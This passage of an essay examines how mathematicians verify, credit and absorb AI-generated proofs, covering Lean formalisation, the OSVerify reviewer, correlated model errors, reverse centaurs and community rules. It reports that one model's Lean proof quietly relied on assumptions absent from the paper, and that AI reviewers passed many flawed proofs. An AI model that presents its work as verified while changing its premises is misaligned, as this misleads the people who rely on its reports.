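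Whether the main theorem solves the Millennium problem depends on a much shorter text, the formal version of the Clay Mathematics Institute's statement. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the statement from the DeepMind library and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. OpenAI's system therefore did not write the statement it had to prove, so it could not have made the problem easier by mistranslating it.

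### A limit on every translator

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can both translate every mathematical text faithfully and always recognise when it should refuse. The proof uses definitions of the form "the least *n* for which this equation has no solution in natural numbers". If no such *n* exists, the text defines nothing, so a faithful translator has to determine whether one does. No algorithm can do this for every polynomial equation with nine or more unknowns, even if it could find out whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which is also impossible in general.

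The theorem rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't establish how often a translator will fail on ordinary mathematics. A cautious system could translate a definition only if it can prove that the object exists. It would reject some good texts, which the theorem allows. The theorem also doesn't prevent people from checking a particular statement.

In practice, the difficulty of checking depends mainly on how much people have to read. They need to check a short, well-known statement such as the Riemann hypothesis carefully only once, even if its proof takes millions of lines. Kontorovich would prefer ten formally verified papers a year to 100 papers a day of which one contains an error, provided he has learned to read the formal statements himself.

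Checking a whole book is much harder, since every definition and theorem could be wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations kept the original meaning. Lean users soon found serious errors. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but the reviewer Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error.

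### AI reviewers of ordinary proofs

Many AI-written proofs have no Lean version, so a person or an AI system has to read the prose. AI reviewers can do this badly. For example, most of the 212 Erdős answers that Aletheia's Verifier passed were flawed.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, try to improve such reviewers with a system called OSVerify. It is often easier to judge a specific objection than to find the flaw in a long proof, so OSVerify separates the two tasks:

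1. A proposer reads the whole proof, then splits it into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each.
2. A validator examines every proposed error several times and decides whether it is serious, minor or imaginary.
3. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator is confident enough that at least one error is serious.

The separation seems to help. In a test on answers to First Proof questions, a model that judged whole proofs ranked a bad case below a good one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it judged specific alleged errors, it did so 90% of the time.

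Nie and colleagues wanted to discard as many false proofs as possible without losing the few correct ones. The table shows the share of false proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct proofs. All figures are for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. "Voting" means asking the model to judge the whole proof 16 times and counting the votes.

| Test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained validator |
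|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, a set of expert-labelled solutions | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The team used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the reviewer, so current models would probably do better on these tests. But the team used the same data to choose the cut-off for rejecting a proof and to measure the results, which tends to inflate them.

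If correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs that pass will still be wrong, as with Aletheia's answers. If ten of 1,000 research-level proofs were correct, then at the First Proof rates voting would pass about 635 false ones and OSVerify about 416. Using OSVerify instead of voting would save an expert from reading more than 200 false proofs.

With stronger models, OSVerify also found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the team checked, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions held after corrections. Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the experts dismissed, so these cases show that the tool is useful but not how accurate it is.

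### When several models agree

Asking several reviewers is more reliable than asking one if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each misread a certain kind of question 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would misread the same question only 0.8% of the time. But if all three had learned the same misleading convention from similar texts, they could misread it together 20% of the time, and asking three would be no more reliable than asking one.

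Eigner and colleagues therefore reject agreement between AI systems as evidence that a formal statement is faithful. They have each checking tool start from the author's exact words instead of another tool's code, so that one tool's error does not spread to the rest. But the same AI model writes the input for all their tools, so it could still make the same mistake each time. They also recommend changing one assumption or constant and rerunning the check. If the check still passes when it should fail, it never used that assumption or constant.

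Models can also miss the same error in a proof. OSVerify found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had overlooked in a paper that settled the Manin constant conjecture, an old problem in number theory. Nie and colleagues report that the reviews used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, which come from different companies.

Formalising a proof is a more independent test, because an argument cannot pass Lean just by sounding plausible. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes gaps in two cases of an AI-assisted proof. Several AI reviews had missed the gaps, which surfaced when GPT-5.6 Sol began writing the proof in Lean. The model repaired them, but its first Lean version relied on assumptions that were not in the paper. A comparison with the manuscript revealed this about a week later.

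### What people still have to do

Lean can check a proof but not whether it answers the intended question, so people still have to confirm that. When Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728, the problem's wording on the website was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* reports that the AI system produced another Lean proof two days later, and that people then accepted the problem as fully solved.

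People also have to search for earlier solutions. *Formal Conjectures* describes a fixed set of 100 statements that its maintainers had marked as open. They have since marked 17 as solved, and they found the answers to three of those already in the literature. Lean would still accept a new proof of any of the three. It also does not require citations, so a valid proof can fail to credit the person whose method it uses.

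Judging a result's value is even harder. In September, Scientific American described the Clay problem as solved as written, but not in the form many experts have in mind, because OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force. Checking the proof in Lean could not settle that disagreement, since both sides accepted that the theorem was true.

A proof may also teach mathematicians less than they hoped. In *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Terence Tao argued that people learn a lot from failed attempts and comparisons with earlier work, and that their writing conveys some of this to readers. A machine's proof can pass every test and lack that insight. Another participant, Eric Vergo, replied that an AI system's failed attempts are easier to preserve than a person's because they are already text. Tao agreed that such records can be valuable and said he had sometimes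 found them more interesting than the final results.

A correct Lean proof passes the check whether a person or a model supplied the key idea, so formal verification can't show who found it. Stricter checking could even make that harder to learn. In the same thread, the mathematician Emily Riehl defended a proposal to require formal verification for AI-written proofs but not for human ones. Timothy Chow warned that most people would hide their AI use if admitting it meant months of work with a proof assistant. People have less reason to hide it now that models can write the Lean version themselves, but applying such a rule would still require evidence of who wrote the proof, which Lean cannot provide.

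## Are researchers being reduced to checking and signing for machine output?

Some mathematicians have spent weeks checking and rewriting machine output, but there is little evidence that this has become their usual job. People who worry about this often combine three claims: that checking takes up more of researchers' time, that researchers have lost control of their work, and that mathematicians will understand less of their own subject. Checking has clearly taken a lot of time in some cases, and researchers have lost some control, though to AI companies rather than to machines. A loss of understanding would be the most serious change, but so far the evidence for it is arguments and personal accounts.

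### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow asks why some people find working with AI hellish while others are delighted with it. His answer, set out in a 2025 column for the magazine Locus, uses two terms from automation theory. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like the chess players who teamed up with computers. A reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine and has to work at its pace.

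A radiologist who reads every scan and then asks a program for a second opinion is a centaur, a person assisted by a machine. If the hospital instead fires nine of its ten radiologists and has the last one approve the program's readings, one a minute, that radiologist must keep up with the program, spot rare mistakes that look plausible, and take the blame for signing if a patient dies. The same program could be used either way, so what matters is who decides how people work with it.

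Doctorow's 2026 book on the subject is mainly about money and power. Introducing an interview with him, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026) summarise his view that the investment bubble and the new arrangements of work matter more than what the technology can do. Willison quotes an earlier talk in which Doctorow says AI companies promise investors that an employer will replace a worker with AI, keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company.

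Universities don't fit this description well. They don't sell proofs in bulk, so they have little reason to fire nine mathematicians and have the tenth approve a model's output. If mathematicians are becoming reverse centaurs, the pressure probably comes from competition and the amount of machine output in their field.

### How much time checking takes

Experts can spend a lot of time finding a few good answers. DeepMind's graders read 50 of Aletheia's Erdős answers for each new solution they found, and referees did roughly 80 to 120 separate readings to judge the 39 answers in First Proof's second batch. But the graders and referees had agreed to take part in a test, so these figures don't measure how mathematicians spend an ordinary week.

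Nobody had agreed to check the catalogue that OpenAI released in October. About 216 of its 372 main results came without a Lean proof. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each of those, the work would take one person 432 weeks, or about nine years. OpenAI's model had spent an average of three hours on each result. The other 156 results also needed some human attention, because someone had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet done so.

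The mathematician Henry Wilton found at least 13 problems in the catalogue that he cares about a lot. He expects that checking and digesting all of those proofs will take months, according to *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Proofs and Prompts' collection of mathematicians' first responses. He says that, at a glance, the quality of the write-ups varies wildly.

Much of this work is unpleasant. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) describes many AI solutions as cryptic, messy and full of unnecessary calculations, and calls them "math slop". Such a proof may be correct and contain important new ideas, but reading it carefully can be awful. Cohn adds that human proofs often start out as slop too, but their authors try hard to clean them up. Mathematicians also get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even if they understand it better than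 whoever made it.

The errors can be subtle, as Doctorow's description suggests. The false step in ChatGPT's answer to First Proof's fifth problem, for example, depended on the difference between "everywhere" and "almost everywhere". Tao points out that people writing a proof usually leave signs of which parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers can use these to see where to slow down. AI systems tend to write every step with the same fluency, so a checker has to be equally suspicious of every line.

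No survey or time-use study seems to have measured how much time researchers now spend checking. The number of papers that need referees is one indirect measure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says its two previous editions drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026 the public list for the next one showed 1,665, more than twice as many, although the organisers had limited each author to five. More submissions mean more refereeing, but these figures don't show how long each paper takes to referee or how much of that work AI now does.

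Researchers may also save more time than they lose. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, which can do in minutes some things that used to take hours. The gain is limited because AI is still bad at some parts of the job and because dynomight insists on understanding the results, which takes time however quickly AI produces the proofs. This is one person's guess, but it describes a human and an AI doing mathematics together.

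Better tools can reduce the burden further. Lean already removes the need to check each step of many proofs, and some systems return nothing when they fail. Aletheia left four of the ten First Proof questions unanswered, which saved people from reading at least four bad proofs. But declining to answer helps only if the remaining answers are reliable, and readers still had to check everything that Anthropic's cautious Siege submitted in October. Tao suggests journals could use AI to filter out submissions with missing citations or inadequate verification, much as they already screen for plagiarism, but he does not think such filters could replace human referees.

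### Who sets the pace

Tristan Buckmaster's work with Levent Alpöge looks like a case of people struggling to keep up with a machine. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". Lean verified it on 22 August, and the two then worked "around the clock" to understand it and make it readable. They released their results 16 days later. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers and described the one on the Euler equations as AI slop.

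Buckmaster and Alpöge had chosen the problem, the approach and the tools, and Buckmaster paid for his group's AI tools from his own research funds. They would have preferred to spend weeks on the papers, but they hurried because of rumours about their work and because OpenAI was about to announce a related result. The proof would have been just as valid in November. The pace came from competition between people, which AI had made much faster.

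OpenAI had more control over the October catalogue than the mathematicians who had to respond to it, because it chose the problems, the release date and the form of the papers. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics complains that mathematicians did not ask for the work. It also accuses OpenAI of disregarding the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), which mathematicians had set up in September at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to the association, the group's first statement began by advising companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

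Mathematicians who have worked on a problem for years need to know whether it has been solved, so in practice they can't ignore the catalogue, even though nobody would fire them for it. Xiaolei Wu, one of the mathematicians whose reactions Proofs and Prompts collected, looked at the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in the field. Mathematicians in that position can still choose what to work on next, but they have fewer of the old questions to choose from and a lot to read first.

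Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, writes that ChatGPT users had already obtained some of the catalogue's results and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published its own versions. Until then, these users were centaurs in Doctorow's sense. Huiberts also thinks experts would soon have found similar results anyway, with or without AI. If so, the release mostly changed who published the results first and how badly they were written up.

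Researchers can also lose control of a project if others use AI to finish it first. In a comment that Willison quotes, Tao warns that a rumour can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve a problem before the original project has reached its potential. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas secret, which would reverse centuries of open science. This fear is reasonable, since OpenAI admits that a rumour helped to start its Navier–Stokes search. It is unknown whether many mathematicians have become more secretive.

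In everyday work, however, researchers still have a lot of choice in how they use AI. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker (2026) says he uses AI to understand ideas that interest him and decides case by case whether to use it for writing. He would be thrilled with the technology if the present moment could last, but he worries about how fast everything around it is changing.

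OpenAI has since tried to involve mathematicians earlier. In a late October post quoted in *AI-assisted science* (Reece, 2026), the company describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to understand the results. Reece expects scientists to become curators who ask the right questions and guide research. That would be a good job, but the shepherds' role seems narrower. They can decline or decide how to explain a result, but OpenAI has already chosen the problems its model worked on.

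### Why people sign for work a machine did

A paper's authors get credit for it, but they also answer questions about it, correct its mistakes, acknowledge sources they missed and withdraw it if the proof fails. They also have a reputation to lose. A model cannot take on these duties, which is why a person wrote the final version of the eigenweights paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a community statement from June 2026, likewise reserves credit and responsibility for people.

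Huiberts takes the same view of anyone who obtains a theorem by prompting a model. Whoever publishes the theorem has to explain what they did, say which steps are new and which are well known, and improve on poor earlier explanations. The person who asked for the proof is therefore responsible for it. Passing that responsibility to a referee would be unfair, because the referee did not choose the problem and may have only a few weeks to find an error.

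In Doctorow's account, the reverse centaur is blamed for mistakes they didn't have enough time to catch. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo were not in that position with their paper on independent sets, because they chose the problem, rewrote the AI's sketch as a proof and could have delayed the paper for as long as they liked. A doctoral student whose supervisor wants 30 machine-written proofs checked by Friday would be much closer to it. This may well happen, but none of the documented cases is like it.

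A more common problem is that nobody takes responsibility. Tao reports that sites such as the Erdős database contain dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many of them, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the argument, and several submitters say they aren't qualified to judge the proofs they submitted. The OpenAI catalogue names only the company as author. OpenAI has corrected and withdrawn papers, so it does accept some responsibility, but a reader who is stuck on a proof has no named author to write to. Wilton objects that leaving out the authors' names implies mathematics is no longer a human activity.

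Tao proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can show they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, with correct attributions. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has verified it.

This test would slow mathematicians down by holding back results they could use. If Lean has verified a theorem, they can safely use it in their own proofs before anyone understands why it is true. The obvious compromise is to publish such results somewhere other than a journal. Tao seems to accept something like this. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* describes his proposal for automatically generated libraries of rough proofs, which people would then refine. Each rough proof would need a warning that no person vouches for it yet.

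A human signature can also mislead readers about who found the proof. If a mathematician signs a theorem that a model proved from a single prompt, readers will assume the mathematician had the idea. The Leiden Declaration therefore asks authors to disclose the tools they used. Although a signature is good evidence of who takes responsibility for a result, readers can only tell who produced it from the disclosure or, better still, the transcript.

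### Whether understanding is being lost

Mathematicians seem to fear a loss of understanding more than anything else, though Doctorow's definition of a reverse centaur doesn't require one. Cohn argues that an answer is of little use by itself, because people who don't understand a subject can't work out what to ask next. They also can't gain that understanding just by reading. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, Cohn says, it has had little impact because other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it.

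In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related argument in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the solution until it could be taught to students. AI companies treat the same problems as benchmarks. The medallists warn that the mass production of "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

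Tao's essay explains this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. When only people could solve hard problems, the number solved was a reasonable measure of how much mathematicians understood. A company can now raise that number by hundreds in a day without anyone understanding more.

A machine proof does not make anyone understand less, though. Most of those theorems had no known proof before the catalogue came out. Understanding would be lost only if people stopped looking for enlightening proofs that they would otherwise have found. That could easily happen if the first proof of a theorem gets all the credit and a later, clearer one gets almost none. But such proofs take years to find, so there is hardly any evidence yet either way.

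Some mathematicians have already learned something from machine proofs. A favourite trick of Roman Sauer's is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He was stunned to find this trick, and two papers that developed it, in the catalogue's solutions to two completely different problems. Someone who learns that a method works far outside its usual area understands it better. In *Mathematics and AI*, the computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) predicts that the results in OpenAI's collection will turn out to be true, but considers it an open question whether the manuscripts contain readable proofs that lead to understanding.

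The danger to students is clearer. Supervisors often choose a problem because working on it will teach the student useful skills. Students can still learn from a problem that a model has solved, as they do from textbook exercises, but they can't build a career on it. Henry Bradford, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, fears that bright young people will no longer have enough reason to spend years learning the craft. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) also reports that experts expect students to suffer most, especially those about to enter the profession.

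These predictions come from people with long experience of training mathematicians and deserve to be taken seriously. They could also be tested. For example, someone could pick 50 results at random from the catalogue and check in October 2027 how many of them at least one person can explain in a seminar. Universities could compare the number of doctoral applicants before and after 2026, although a fall might have other causes.

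### What mathematicians have done about it

The Leiden Declaration came first. It grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed its 23 recommendations, which are addressed to mathematicians, their organisations, funders and policymakers. The declaration recommends that authors disclose their tools and make refereeing easier by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs. It also advises them to actively look for the sources of an AI system's ideas, and to say so in the paper if they cannot find them. These sensible habits move some of the checking from the referee back to the author.

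The Fields medallists' declaration is mainly a warning. It calls for urgent action by mathematicians, AI companies and society, but does not say exactly what they should do. The medallists still say AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical understanding.

Theoretical computer scientists have made more specific changes. The STOC 2027 programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its new rules limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and referees may use AI. The video is close to Tao's test, but someone could memorise a script. Answering an expert's questions live would be harder to fake.

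Hiring may matter more than conferences, because it determines what young researchers spend their time on. Lance Fortnow's post *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty to have hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones. Committees would also test how well candidates understand those works. A candidate with 30 machine-written papers would have no advantage over one with three good ones. The limit could be unfair to someone who really did write ten excellent papers, but a committee can't properly read ten papers by every applicant anyway.

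None of these rules applies to a company that publishes on its own website. OpenAI doesn't need a university job, and Wilton complains that it does not submit its results to journals. So far, the main response to the catalogue itself has been to improve its write-ups. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite students, professors and enthusiasts to revise them, saying they can be hard to understand and lack citations. They are also looking for volunteers in each field to review the revisions.

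This project is probably the closest that mathematicians have come to being reverse centaurs, since unpaid people are correcting a company's machine-written papers. Huiberts would say that the work is OpenAI's responsibility. Faisal (2026) reports in *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* that Tao said in November that AI companies treat their proofs as an unwanted by-product of training and do only "minimal cleanup". But the volunteers can choose which papers to revise and stop whenever they like, and they may learn a lot of mathematics.

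Tao is still positive about AI in general. He wants mathematicians to form large teams of people and AI systems, which he calls "Big Math". *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), a summary of his talk, argues for using AI to sustain the mathematical community instead of concentrating on automated problem solving. His August essay asks mathematicians to give less prestige to being first with a proof and more to explaining, refereeing and teaching it. If hiring committees did that, a young mathematician who turned an unreadable machine proof into a clear one could be hired for that work.
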